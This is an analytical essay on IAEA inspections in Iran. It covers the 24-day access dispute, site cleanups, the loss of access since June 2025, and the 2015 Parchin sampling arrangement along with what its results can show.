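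The two sides disagreed less about the physics than their statements suggest. Moniz was talking about uranium, and the critics were mostly talking about cases with little or none, so both claims could be true. The question was which kind of cheating mattered more, and whether Iran could build a weapon from activities too small to leave traces. Those activities alone would not be enough, because Iran would still need enriched uranium. If it already had the uranium, or could take it from a declared plant, the small activities would matter a great deal.

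### What the cases say about each claim

Kalaye Electric is the strongest evidence for Moniz's position. Iran had about five months there, roughly six times the 24-day limit, and the swipes still contained enriched uranium. At Turquzabad, crews had about three months and an open yard, and uranium remained there too. A crew with only 24 days would presumably have had less chance of removing it.

That argument overlooks that a crew with plenty of time may still not make much effort. At Kalaye, crews left the ventilation system in one building untouched. If much of the uranium that inspectors found came from that building, they benefited from an oversight, and Albright's warning about mistakes applies. However, crews made some mistake of this kind at all three sites where there had been much uranium to clean up. The inspectors could have been lucky each time, but it is more likely that perfect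 cleaning is hard.

The cases relevant to the critics, Lavisan-Shian and Parchin, support the claim about small jobs better than the claim about 24 days. The demolition of Lavisan-Shian may have taken up to four months. At Parchin, the first demolition came within about three months of the IAEA naming the building, and work continued for years. Neither case shows that a crew could have done enough in 24 days. Cleaning a single room is a much smaller job, though, and no public case shows whether that would be enough time for it.

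If work involves no uranium, the operators don't need to clean the site and only have to move the equipment. The removal of more than a dozen containers from Turquzabad gives some idea of how much lorries can move. Even a 24-hour deadline would not help much with some of this work, because engineers can move a warhead design on a disk in an afternoon. The 24-day limit mattered most for work that would take more than a day but less than 24 days to remove. A workshop full of machine tools or a small group of centrifuges probably falls in that range, which is why the critics chose those examples.

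Satellites only partly solve the problem. Obama was right that people would be watching, and outsiders did see earthworks or demolition at Lavisan-Shian, Parchin, Turquzabad and Marivan. The images gave the IAEA reason to press Iran, but they could not show what was inside a closed lorry or replace the surfaces that had been removed.

The deal's 24-day limit also began only with a written request for access, which came after a round of questions and answers that had no deadline. At Marivan, the IAEA asked its questions in 2019 and formally requested access in January 2020, and crews were at work on the site in between. A strict 24-day limit from the request would have brought inspectors there in February 2020 instead of September. They might then have found the bunker standing and had more time to argue for entry to it, but part of the support area would still have been gone.

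Nobody appears to have used the procedure in that dispute. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Western members had only four of the five votes the text required on the Joint Commission. The IAEA relied instead on the Additional Protocol and its own Board, and Iran gave way in August 2020 after the Board passed a resolution. The 24-day deadline depended on governments willing to enforce it, and the United States had left within three years of the deal.

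### No access since June 2025

The waits at Kalaye and Marivan were short compared with the present one. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. They have not returned to any of the bombed facilities, which include all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

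On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency told its member states that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

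In 2021, Iran stopped applying a rule that requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA says Iran had no right to drop the rule unilaterally. Under the rule, inspectors should have known about the Isfahan plant long before they had one day to get there.

The stock that the IAEA did know about is a more urgent concern. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified all but eight kilograms. At that enrichment, the stock contains about ten times as much uranium-235 as the IAEA thinks a state might need to make one bomb. The agency aims to detect the diversion of even one such amount of highly enriched uranium within a month. By 13 November 2026, 518 days had passed since the date of the estimate, more than twenty times the disputed 24 days.

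Moniz's argument does not help here because it concerned places where no uranium should be, so that a single unexplained particle would be significant. Enriched particles are expected at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and finding them would only confirm what Iran has already declared. Inspectors need to know whether the material itself is still there. As uranium hexafluoride, the 440.9 kilograms would weigh about 650 kilograms and fill about 130 litres as a solid, although operators have to divide it among many small cylinders. People can move the cylinders without leaving more traces than the plant already has. The inspectors would have to find the cylinders, weigh them and measure what they contain. If the bombing buried or damaged some of them, even an honest count might not balance.

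Iran allowed some inspections elsewhere for a while. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, and by mid-November the IAEA had inspected the Bushehr power plant and several undamaged facilities in Tehran. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought new attacks on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, asked the Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

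The agency's report of 13 November was milder in tone. In it, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps towards the return of inspectors. But it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material.

At the Board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, Murphy reported. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's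 *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran has a point about how the interruption began. Inspectors were due at Isfahan on the day the attacks started, and the United States, one of the four governments now demanding access, took part in the bombing. The attacks explain the first weeks of delay much better than they explain the next seventeen months, and the delay has the same effect on the evidence whoever caused it.

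*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, than in any earlier year. Over the summer, CNN had identified repairs there and at Parchin in satellite images, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

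A third underground complex, at Behjatabad between Isfahan and Natanz, has grown quickly since December 2025. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* reported that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, who studied images from 24 November, could not tell its purpose and had no evidence that it held the missing uranium.

The images most like the older cases come from Min-Zadayi, a complex in north-east Tehran that Israel bombed in March 2026 and described as a secret weapons development site. Ynet, citing the Institute's analysis, reported that by September and October crews had removed rubble and repaired the hillside, and traffic had returned. An anonymous account on X claims that equipment from Turquzabad had gone to Min-Zadayi. If the claim is true, it would tell the IAEA where the equipment went, which the agency has been asking since 2019. But nobody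 has verified the claim, and no inspector has visited the site.

There are ordinary reasons to clear rubble after an air raid, so the work at Min-Zadayi is harder to interpret as concealment than the work at Parchin, where Iran rebuilt an idle compound just after the IAEA had named it. The bombing at Min-Zadayi also destroyed some of the surfaces that inspectors would have wanted to swab. If inspectors ever get in and find a floor missing, they may be unable to tell whether a bomb or a clean-up crew removed it.

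## Parchin 2015: samples collected by the inspected state

The IAEA's wait for access to Parchin ended in September 2015 with a compromise in which Iranian technicians wiped surfaces at the suspected location and the IAEA took the cloths to Vienna for analysis. Opponents of the nuclear deal called this self-inspection. The IAEA replied that the samples were authentic. That was probably true, but it did not fully answer the objection, because the technicians could have taken authentic samples from the wrong part of the room.

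### One sentence in the Road-map

The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) set a five-month timetable for settling every open question about Iran's alleged weapons work. Amano signed it in Vienna on 14 July, the day of the nuclear deal, with Ali Akbar Salehi, who by then headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Iran had to answer the IAEA's questions in writing by 15 August and complete all the agreed activities by 15 October. Amano had to give the Board of Governors a final assessment by 15 December.

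The two men stated only that they had agreed "another separate arrangement" on Parchin, and they kept its terms confidential. Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, said he had told the senators that he was legally obliged to protect such information. This was normal for the agency. Hibbs and Shea (2015), in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*, pointed out that the IAEA has safeguards agreements with 180 countries, all with similar protections, and would also have refused an Iranian parliamentarian who asked for documents about the United States. But Congress was about to vote on the nuclear deal without being able to read one of the arrangements that went with it.

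The timetable put pressure on both sides. Charbonneau and Irish (2015) reported in *Experts urge release of details of IAEA inspection at Iran site* that Iran could not get sanctions relief until the IAEA was satisfied with its answers. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2017) argued in *Revisiting Parchin* that the IAEA accepted poor terms because of political pressure and fear of derailing the deal. That is plausible, but the agency also had little legal leverage. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol in 2015, and diplomats said that Iran had made the compromise a condition for any investigation at Parchin, so the IAEA may have had no other way to get samples.

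### The leaked draft

On 19 August 2015 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at Parchin. Its reporter had been allowed to transcribe, but not keep, a draft of the confidential arrangement, and the AP published the transcript the next day as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). The draft is dated 11 July. Two anonymous officials told the AP that the final version was no different.

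Under the draft, Iran would first give the IAEA photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns". It would then provide seven environmental samples from inside one building that the IAEA had identified, and samples from two points outside the Parchin complex. The draft does not include a reason for the outside points, but these samples could show how much uranium the surrounding area normally contains. Iranian staff would use Iran's "authenticated equipment", presumably checked by the IAEA, along with the IAEA's containers and seals. Afterwards the Director General and his head of safeguards would visit as guests of the government, and the two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

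The Associated Press made its story more alarming than the draft justified. Its first report quoted the words about Iran's equipment but left out the end of the same sentence, which mentions the IAEA's containers and seals. It also inferred that the agency would be barred from visiting the site, although the draft contains no such ban and provides for a visit by Amano.

Others doubted that the document was real. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official who had described the sampling procedure, told HuffPost (*Former Nuclear Safeguards Official Says Parchin Document Looks Fake*) that he had found 13 instances of wrong terminology or of practices inconsistent with safeguards. He compared it with the forged letters, leaked before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that claimed Saddam Hussein was buying uranium from Niger. The transcript also calls the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic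 Republic, although a reporter copying in a hurry could have made that mistake.

Cheryl Rofer, who had worked at Los Alamos for 35 years and taken environmental samples there, raised a more substantial objection in *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong* (Rofer, 2015). She explained that such an agreement should contain or refer to a sampling plan, which would set out what residues the alleged experiments might have left, where to look for them, what kind of sample to take and how laboratories would analyse it. The draft has nothing of the kind. She thought it might be a very early draft or an outline.

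The Associated Press said it had obtained the text from one source and confirmed it with two others who had firsthand knowledge of the final version. Fox News' *Copy of Iran side deal backs reports Tehran would have major role* (2016) also reported having a copy, possibly from the same source. Amano objected to how people had interpreted the arrangement, but according to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin*, an analysis by an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, the IAEA did not dispute that the draft was authentic.

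The events of September support the draft. Iranian staff collected the samples, and Amano then visited with his head of safeguards, in the order that the Associated Press had published a month earlier. A forger could more easily have guessed one of these events than the whole sequence. The draft could be genuine even if Rofer's objection is right, if the two sides signed a short political text and put the technical instructions in a separate document. The outline is therefore probably genuine, but the number of samples is less certain because neither side gave it in its public statements in September.

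### What happened in September

The table reconstructs the procedure. "Confirmed" means the IAEA described the step publicly and Iran did not contradict it. "Reported" means the information comes from anonymous diplomats, the leaked draft or only one side.

| Step | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of location | The location the IAEA had asked to see since 2012 | Confirmed |
| Choice of spots | The IAEA agreed to them | Confirmed |
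| How the IAEA chose the spots | Possibly from Iranian videos | Unknown |
| Wiping | Iranian staff did it | Confirmed |
| Inspectors absent from the building | Iran said so, and the IAEA's own report implies it | Confirmed indirectly |
| Inspectors elsewhere at Parchin | Diplomats said so, Iran denied it | Reported |
| Video and still cameras | They recorded the sampling | Confirmed |
| Live pictures or later recordings | Accounts differ | Unknown |
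| GPS tracking | It recorded where the sampling took place | Confirmed |
| IAEA containers and seals | The draft requires them | Reported |
| Who sealed the bags, and when | No public account | Unknown |
| Handover | Iran gave the samples to IAEA staff, who had them in Vienna by 21 September | Confirmed |
| Duplicate samples kept in reserve | Defenders of the arrangement expected them | Unknown |
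| Visit by Amano and Varjoranta | 20 September, after the sampling | Confirmed |

In August Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, denied that Iranian experts would inspect nuclear sites in place of IAEA staff, according to The Jewish Press (2015). But on 21 September Tasnim's *Parchin Samples Taken without IAEA Inspectors’ Presence* quoted him as saying that only Iranian experts had taken the samples, with no inspectors present. The two statements are just about compatible, because Iran does not regard Parchin as a nuclear site and taking samples is only part of an inspection.

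Amano would not say whether any of his staff had been at the site during the sampling, according to the Financial Tribune. But in the report he submitted that day, reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015), he wrote that the sampling had taken place in the days before his visit on 20 September, and that this visit was the agency's first to the location. This implies that no inspector was in the building when the Iranians wiped its walls for samples.

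Inspectors may have been elsewhere in the complex. Four diplomats had told Charbonneau and Irish beforehand that IAEA staff would be at Parchin but not next to the technicians. The complex is so large that this could mean the next building or several kilometres away. Kamalvandi contradicted the diplomats, but he had a political reason to do so, since Iran had told its public that foreign experts would not enter Parchin. The diplomats thought Iran would resist publishing the arrangement for the same reason.

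It is also unclear how the inspectors watched. AFP's *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* (2015) reported that IAEA and Iranian officials had earlier said satellites and location technology could verify the monitoring in real time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* (2015) described another possibility, that Iranian staff may have filmed the inside of the building and sent the videos to the inspectors, who then chose where to sample. The staff would then have filmed themselves taking the samples and handed over that footage with the cloths. This version fits the draft, which lists the photographs and videos before the samples.

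An inspector watching live could ask the technician to stop, turn the camera and take a sample from a crack behind the door. With a recording, the inspector would notice the crack later and have to ask Iran to go back and sample it.

The visit came too late to guide the sampling. Inspectors normally look around a building before deciding where to wipe, but Amano and Varjoranta saw the refurbishment and the odd floor at Parchin only after the cloths had been collected. The IAEA did not report a second round of sampling. Kamalvandi called their visit a formality and said it had covered repairs to a landslide-damaged road to a nearby dam. The two men also concluded that a small extension to another building was of no concern.

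### Four properties of a sample

The Parchin swipes were self-collected evidence, meaning that the inspected party gathered the raw material and outsiders analysed it. This is better than a statement from the same party, because a laboratory can find something that the collector did not expect or want it to find. How much better depends on four properties, which people in the dispute often ran together:

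- **Authentic:** the sample comes from the stated place, and nobody has swapped or altered it.
- **Representative:** someone took it where traces would be if there were any.
- **Complete:** the inspected party handed over everything it collected.
- **Independent:** the inspected party did not decide what the inspectors could see.

A swipe sample from a freshly painted wall can be authentic but unrepresentative. If technicians take twenty swipes and hand over seven, all seven may be authentic, but the set is incomplete. Even if inspectors receive every swipe, their sampling is not independent if the host chose which room to open.

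Some invented numbers show how far representativeness can matter when the other properties are secure. Suppose that one spot in twenty inside a refurbished building still holds enough uranium to detect, and that technicians take seven swipes at random. The chance that at least one swipe touches such a spot is:

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30 per cent

An experienced inspector who could look for old drains and unpainted corners might raise the chance of success at each spot to one in three. At least one of seven swipes would then succeed about 94 per cent of the time. If the host steered the sampling towards new plaster, where the chance was one in a hundred, the figure would be about 7 per cent, although laboratories would still receive seven authentic swipes.

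### Which safeguard secured which property

An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a sample bag since it was sealed, but a technician could have put the wrong cloth in beforehand. The cameras therefore had to film each cloth continuously as it went from its sealed package to the wall and into the bag.

Rofer described how inspectors could trust pictures from a room they are not allowed to enter. On the day of the sampling, IAEA and Iranian staff together buy sealed memory cards and a small, distinctive object such as a toy. They load the cards into the cameras in front of each other and seal the cameras. The Iranian team then goes to the building while the inspectors wait at the nearest point that Iran allows. The toy has to appear in every picture, so nobody can substitute pictures from an earlier day. Afterwards the inspectors check the seals and the two sides review the pictures.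 Rofer was describing a possible procedure, and the IAEA did not say whether it used anything similar at Parchin.

Satellite signals weaken indoors, and ordinary GPS receivers are accurate only to within a few metres even in the open. Tracking could show that the technicians were in the right building, but it could hardly show which wall they had wiped, so the inspectors needed the film to check that.

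Together these measures made it difficult to swap the cloths. Iran would have had to fake continuous footage, defeat the seals or exchange cloths by sleight of hand in front of several cameras. It also had little reason to risk getting caught, because it had already spent three years replacing the room's surfaces.

The safeguards did much less to ensure that the samples were representative. The main one was the IAEA's agreement to each sampling spot, and its value depended on what the inspectors could see on a screen. In an interview reprinted in HR Voices' *Parchin Inspection Plan Won’t Work, IAEA’s Credibility On the Line, Says Ex-Deputy*, Olli Heinonen said that photographs and videos make it difficult to recognise changes such as false walls. An inspector in the room could tap on a wall, look behind a radiator or smell fresh paint in one corner.

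Hibbs and Shea proposed that inspectors ask their hosts to remove any new surface so that they could sample what was behind it. Rofer noted that paint chips or cores drilled from a wall may give more information than swipes. Either method would have helped more at Parchin than better cameras. It is not known whether the IAEA asked for either, and the draft refers only to "environmental samples".

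Who takes the samples matters in fewer ways than the public argument suggested. Rofer wrote that it makes no difference if the sampling plan and the chain of custody are sound. This is nearly right about whether the samples are authentic. A reluctant technician could press lightly, but in the laboratory tests of wipes mentioned earlier, pressing harder did not help much. The technician could do more harm by moving the cloth a few centimetres, from the joint between wall and floor to the smooth plaster above it. Only an inspector who had specified the exact spot and could see it clearly would notice.

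It was easier to ensure that Iran returned every sample than to ensure that the samples represented the site. If the IAEA issued a fixed number of kits, it could count them when they came back. Iran would also have had trouble knowing which cloths to withhold, because a hand-held counter cannot detect a few particles. If Iran filmed the sampling and then transferred the files, inspectors would need a way to check that nobody had cut out a section, such as sealed cameras or a live feed.

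Independence was the weakest of the four. The IAEA chose the questions, but under the draft Iran had to agree to the locations in the photographs and videos and could invoke military concerns. The arrangement also left out the northernmost building.

The next table sets out what each safeguard could secure, if it worked as intended.

| Safeguard | Authentic | Representative | Complete | Independent |
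|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA kits and seals | Yes, once sealed | No | Yes, if someone counts the kits | No |
| Continuous filming | Yes, if unbroken | Partly | Partly | Only if live and directed by inspectors |
| GPS tracking | Partly | No | No | No |
| IAEA agreement to the spots | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Duplicate samples, if taken | Yes, after collection | No | No | No |
| Amano's visit | No | Too late to help | No | Partly |

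Duplicate samples, unusually, protect the inspected state as well. Hibbs and Shea expected each side to keep its own set, with another stored under joint seals in case the results differed. Iran could then check that nobody had added uranium to the cloths after they left the country. Having Iranian technicians wipe the surfaces similarly protected the IAEA, because Iran could hardly claim that the two particles the laboratories found had come from an inspector's clothing.

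### The IAEA's defence

The agency first responded to the leaked draft in August, when Amano said in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that he was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had given Iran responsibility for inspections. He called the arrangements technically sound. A month later, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, he acknowledged that the Iranian side had taken the swipe samples. He said that the agency had been responsible for the process and had monitored it, and that it could confirm "the integrity of the sampling process and the authenticity of the samples".

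Amano said that the samples were authentic and came from "places of interest" to the agency, but he did not say that his inspectors would have chosen the same places if they had been free to walk around. In the same remarks, he repeated that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had undermined effective verification. Both statements can be true, because a reliable sampling procedure cannot recover evidence from a wall that has already been removed.

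Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, listed twelve elements of sample-taking, from written instructions, risk assessments and training to transport, analysis and reporting, and said that Iran's representatives had taken part in only one. Any break in the chain of custody would have forced the process to stop and start again. Independent reviewers check the process, and the agency does not proceed if it finds a weakness it cannot eliminate.

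This is the best argument for the samples' authenticity, and it deserves more weight than critics gave it. But counting elements makes Iran's part seem smaller than it was. Iran did the swiping, which is the only element in which someone touches the evidence, and several of the other eleven exist to protect that step. Varjoranta was also describing his own agency's procedure, and outsiders could not check how closely the inspectors followed it at Parchin.

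The Associated Press's *UN nuclear chief pushes back against critics of his agency's Iran probe* (2015) reported that by 24 September Amano was "very sure" the samples were authentic. He had earlier said he was confident "so far". He gave no new public evidence for his increased confidence.

### The critics and the outside defenders

Heinonen, Albright and Serena Kelleher-Vergantini argued that video alone was unlikely to ensure that samples were representative or to reveal weaknesses in the modifications. They said trained inspectors had to examine the building closely, especially in a country that had broken its safeguards obligations before. The Tower, an outlet strongly critical of the nuclear deal, quoted their paper at length.

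Amano's assurances do not meet this objection. He defended the claim that the samples came from the chosen spots, while Heinonen and his co-authors were asking whether those were the right spots. The IAEA could have answered them better by explaining how its staff chose the spots and whether Iran had refused any. Heinonen and Albright both pressed for the details to be published. Heinonen told Charbonneau and Irish that there was no reason to keep such an unusual approach confidential without a special economic or security ground. Jeffrey Lewis, the founder of Arms Control Wonk, replied that releasing the details under pressure would damage other countries' trust in the agency.

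Lewis had a point about the full text, which might have described the inside of a military site. But the IAEA could have disclosed whether its inspectors watched the sampling live without revealing anything about Iranian explosives. It had already discussed the cameras and GPS in public, so what it kept confidential depended partly on its own choice or on what Iran would accept.

On 21 September the Republican representatives Mike Pompeo, Peter Roskam and Lee Zeldin said the news from Parchin appeared to confirm that Iran could "self-inspect its own nuclear sites", according to The Washington Times (2015). Josh Earnest, the White House press secretary, said the Parchin inspection disproved the critics' claims. The IAEA agreed to the sampling spots, held the samples and controlled the analysis, so Iran did not inspect itself. But Iranian staff did the physical work in a building that no inspector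 had entered, which was close to what the critics had predicted. The argument had little practical effect by then, because the period for Congress to review the deal had ended the previous week.

Some defenders had described a stricter procedure than the one that took place. In his August article for the Arms Control Association, Rauf wrote that Iranian technicians could take the swipes without necessarily compromising the exercise if they did it "in the physical presence and direct line of sight of IAEA inspectors". Hibbs and Shea also expected inspectors to observe closely. The agency's own account of its first visit to the location shows that Rauf's condition was not met. Their articles were reasonable forecasts of what the IAEA would insist on, but people who cited them after September to defend the actual procedure were relying on a safeguard that was missing.

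Rofer's argument is stronger because she considered the case in which inspectors could not enter the building. Her method requires a detailed written plan and inspectors who can watch the filming live or review the footage before accepting the samples. Varjoranta's account is consistent with this method but does not show that his staff used it.

### Was there a precedent?

Varjoranta said that the agency had cooperated "in this manner" with more than 40 member states. He had just referred to letting states "participate in certain verification activities", and he named no country. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency*, an Associated Press report, described this more specifically, as more than 40 instances of countries using their own nationals to take samples. At a declared plant, a worker might draw a sample while an inspector watches, and the agency would also have the plant's accounts to compare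 it with.

Heinonen said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had its own staff collect the environmental samples. In the paper with Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, he wrote that earlier cases of sampling by a state's own staff had involved a danger of contamination, and that inspectors had been present. The IAEA did not publicly give a counterexample.

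The Wisconsin Project compared Parchin with several cases of managed access, in which a state may cover equipment or switch off computers during an inspection. At Brazil's Resende enrichment plant, which had centrifuges designed by the navy, a 2004 agreement reportedly kept inspectors from seeing the machines. They could see the supporting pipes and had full access to the stations where uranium enters and leaves, so they could still check the uranium accounts by measuring what went in and what came out.

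Lewis suggested South Africa as a precedent. In 1993 South Africans filmed themselves destroying nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert for the IAEA to review. As at Parchin, the state did the work and recorded it. But inspectors had visited the shafts before the demolition, so they knew what the film should show, and they returned afterwards to confirm that the shafts were unusable.

Iran had imposed fewer restrictions during the two inspections of Parchin in 2005. According to Heinonen's account in Arms Control Law's *Reviewing Parchin* (2015), inspectors could enter any building in the sector they had chosen, and each inspection covered more than five buildings and included soil and other environmental samples. Parchin's military purpose was the same in 2015, so it cannot by itself explain why inspectors had to stay out of the room that year.

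The IAEA had precedents for parts of the Parchin arrangement, including help from the host state, filmed activities and restrictions at sensitive sites. But none of the cases described by the arrangement's defenders or critics combined an investigation of suspected weapons work with sampling by the suspected state and no inspector present where the samples were taken. In Brazil and South Africa, inspectors gave up seeing something they could check in another way, whereas at Parchin they gave up directly examining the surfaces that might have held the evidence.

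Heinonen also feared that Parchin would become the standard for other military and suspect sites. This mostly did not happen. Inspectors later took their own samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, where the IAEA could rely on the Additional Protocol, which gave its inspectors the right to do so. Albright, Burkhard and their co-authors argued more convincingly that the 2015 arrangement made it harder for the agency to return to Parchin itself.

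## What a weak result from a cleaned site can show

About ten weeks after Iranian technicians took swipe samples at Parchin, the IAEA reported the laboratory results to its Board of Governors. The samples contained a little processed uranium, too little to prove anything, and no trace of the chemicals that Iran said it had kept in the building. Officials and commentators drew different conclusions from these results, and some relied on them more than anyone should rely on samples from a rebuilt room.

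### The finding in the footnote

In a footnote to its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA reported that the samples contained two particles that "appear to be chemically man-modified particles of natural uranium". The uranium had its natural mix of isotopes, so it had not been enriched, but the particles' composition and shape pointed to processing. The agency added that so few particles were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material".

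According to the main text, the laboratories detected no explosive compounds, or ingredients for them, that would have indicated the long-term storage Iran had described. The agency used this as part of its case against Iran's account of the building.

Outsiders can learn little from the footnote because it omits the number of swipes, the compound in the particles and which cloths held them. They cannot tell from it whether the two particles came from the same spot. The leaked draft of the sampling arrangement provided for samples from two points outside the complex, but the assessment contains no results for them.

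Kelley had hoped Amano's party would note the size of the doors and the lifting capacity of any overhead crane, since workers would have had to take a 200-tonne steel vessel out in pieces. New plaster would not have hidden these details, and either would have helped, but the assessment mentions neither.

### Rival readings

The IAEA treated the particles as inconclusive, and its broader judgement of Iran hardly depended on them. It had found that Iran developed detonators and an explosive initiation system with features relevant to a nuclear device, and modelled such a device on computers. It judged that the coordinated effort before the end of 2003 had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December 2015.

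Iran's reply appears in the IAEA's *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). Iran listed eleven passages of the assessment that it said agreed with its position, including the observation that Amano and his head of safeguards had seen no chamber. Iran claimed to have supplied undeniable proof against the allegations about Parchin, but did not mention the particles or the missing chemicals.

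Iran also quoted selectively. The agency had corrected the site of an alleged 2003 experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a location called Marivan. Iran cited only half of that correction as confirmation that no experiment had taken place in the region. The passage about the chamber is accurate, but an empty room in September 2015 is weak evidence about what stood there in 2003.

American officials went slightly further than the IAEA. Solomon (2016), in *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work*, reported that the Obama administration considered the particles consistent with evidence linking Parchin to a past weapons programme. The finding did not change US intelligence's view that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. A senior official quoted in Hot Air's *U.S. says uranium discovery at Iranian plant last year points to prior weapons work* (2016) said the two particles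 "by themselves don't definitively prove anything".

Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, was more concerned about the agency's follow-up. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo for the Washington think tank FDD, he wrote that asking for new samples was the standard step after an inconclusive finding. None of the IAEA's reports up to July 2016 indicated that it had done so, and Iranian officials had said the visit would not be repeated.

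The journalist Gareth Porter drew the opposite conclusion from the Americans in Truthout's *IAEA’s Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims*. He followed Kelley in arguing that tungsten, the substitute metal the IAEA had mentioned in 2011, was unsuitable for hydrodynamic tests, so Iran would have had to use natural uranium, which swipes would have picked up. Since the laboratories found only two particles, Porter concluded that no such tests had taken place at Parchin.

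He overstated how far the IAEA had retreated from its earlier claims. He wrote that the final assessment did not refer to Marivan or to the foreign expert, but it discusses both, and it still presents the cylinder in connection with hydrodynamic tests. His assumption that swipes would have picked up the uranium is a more serious problem. The alleged tests took place inside a sealed vessel that was gone by 2015, and Iran had since refurbished the room around it. Experiments on the initiation of explosives, another suspected use of the chamber, involve no uranium, as Kelley had also pointed out, so a clean sample could not count against them.

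Porter had a stronger argument about the chemicals. He noted that drums might leave no detectable residue, and that the IAEA had designed its sampling to find nuclear particles. Porter relied on the near-absence of uranium but doubted that the absence of chemical residue meant much, while the IAEA did roughly the reverse. Both results came from the same refurbished building, so anyone who discounts one because of the building work should discount the other too.

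### What the archive adds

The photographs from the archive that Israel seized changed the argument about Parchin much more than the swipes had. In 2015 Kelley could write that nobody had published a reliable image of the chamber. Albright and colleagues matched the new pictures to satellite images and could also put a limit on their date. One outdoor photograph shows a security fence that was gone by May 2012, so it dates from before most of the clean-up.

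Other photographs show a large vessel under construction in a factory. Kelley had doubted that the alleged manufacturer, the Azarab works in Arak, could make one. The evidence that the factory is Azarab is weak, because Albright and his co-authors could only compare the interior in the photographs with the outside of the works. But the pictures are good evidence that somebody in Iran built such a vessel.

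The archive also contains evidence about the two particles. The safety report on the February 2003 test calls the material "U" in one place. Someone in protective clothing collected residue near the point of the explosion and by the door. The readings there and in the waste were above background but below the American safety limits that the report's author applied. Albright and his co-authors think the object was a neutron source containing uranium. Slides from May 2003 show neutron detectors placed against the chamber.

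A uranium level below a safety limit can still mean a great many particles. Suppose the washing water came to 1,000 litres and held 10 micrograms of uranium per litre, a third of the American limit for drinking water. It would have carried 10 milligrams of uranium, enough for about 2 billion uranium dioxide particles one micrometre across. If one in a million of these had settled in the hall, there would have been about 2,000. Inspectors who found one in 1,000 of those would expect to find two, even if nobody had cleaned the hall. This matches the real result because of the numbers chosen here, but the calculation shows that a genuine test could leave very little behind.

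Albright and his co-authors cite the 2015 particles as a reason to read "U" as uranium. This is fair, but it means the document containing the "U" is not fully independent confirmation of the particles. Israel also chose what to publish, and it released five slides out of ten or more from the presentation on neutron measurement. Even so, the photographs and the safety report are much stronger evidence about the building than the swipes.

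### How far a clean result should change a judgement

The reasoning in the Lavisan-Shian example has a general form. Let d be the chance that the samples would have revealed past work if there had been any, and p the probability of past work before sampling. If a site with no past work always tests clean, then:

probability after a clean result = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table starts from p = 50 per cent and gives the result for several values of d. Three of these values come from the invented examples in the discussion of particles and of the Parchin sampling.

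| Situation | Chance of detection (d) | Probability of past work after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact building with much uranium dust | 99% | 1% |
| Crews removed 99.99% of the particles | 63% | 27% |
| Seven random swipes in a refurbished room | 30% | 41% |
| Crews removed 99.999% of the particles | 9.5% | 47.5% |
| The work used no nuclear material | 0% | 50% |

A clean result nearly clears the site if d is 99 per cent but changes almost nothing if d is 9.5 per cent. Porter's conclusion about Parchin holds only if d is near the top of the table, but the circumstances suggest it is much lower. The same calculation applies to the chemicals. If stored chemicals would have left detectable traces after the refurbishment only one time in three, finding no traces should lower a 50 per cent belief in Iran's account to 40 per cent.

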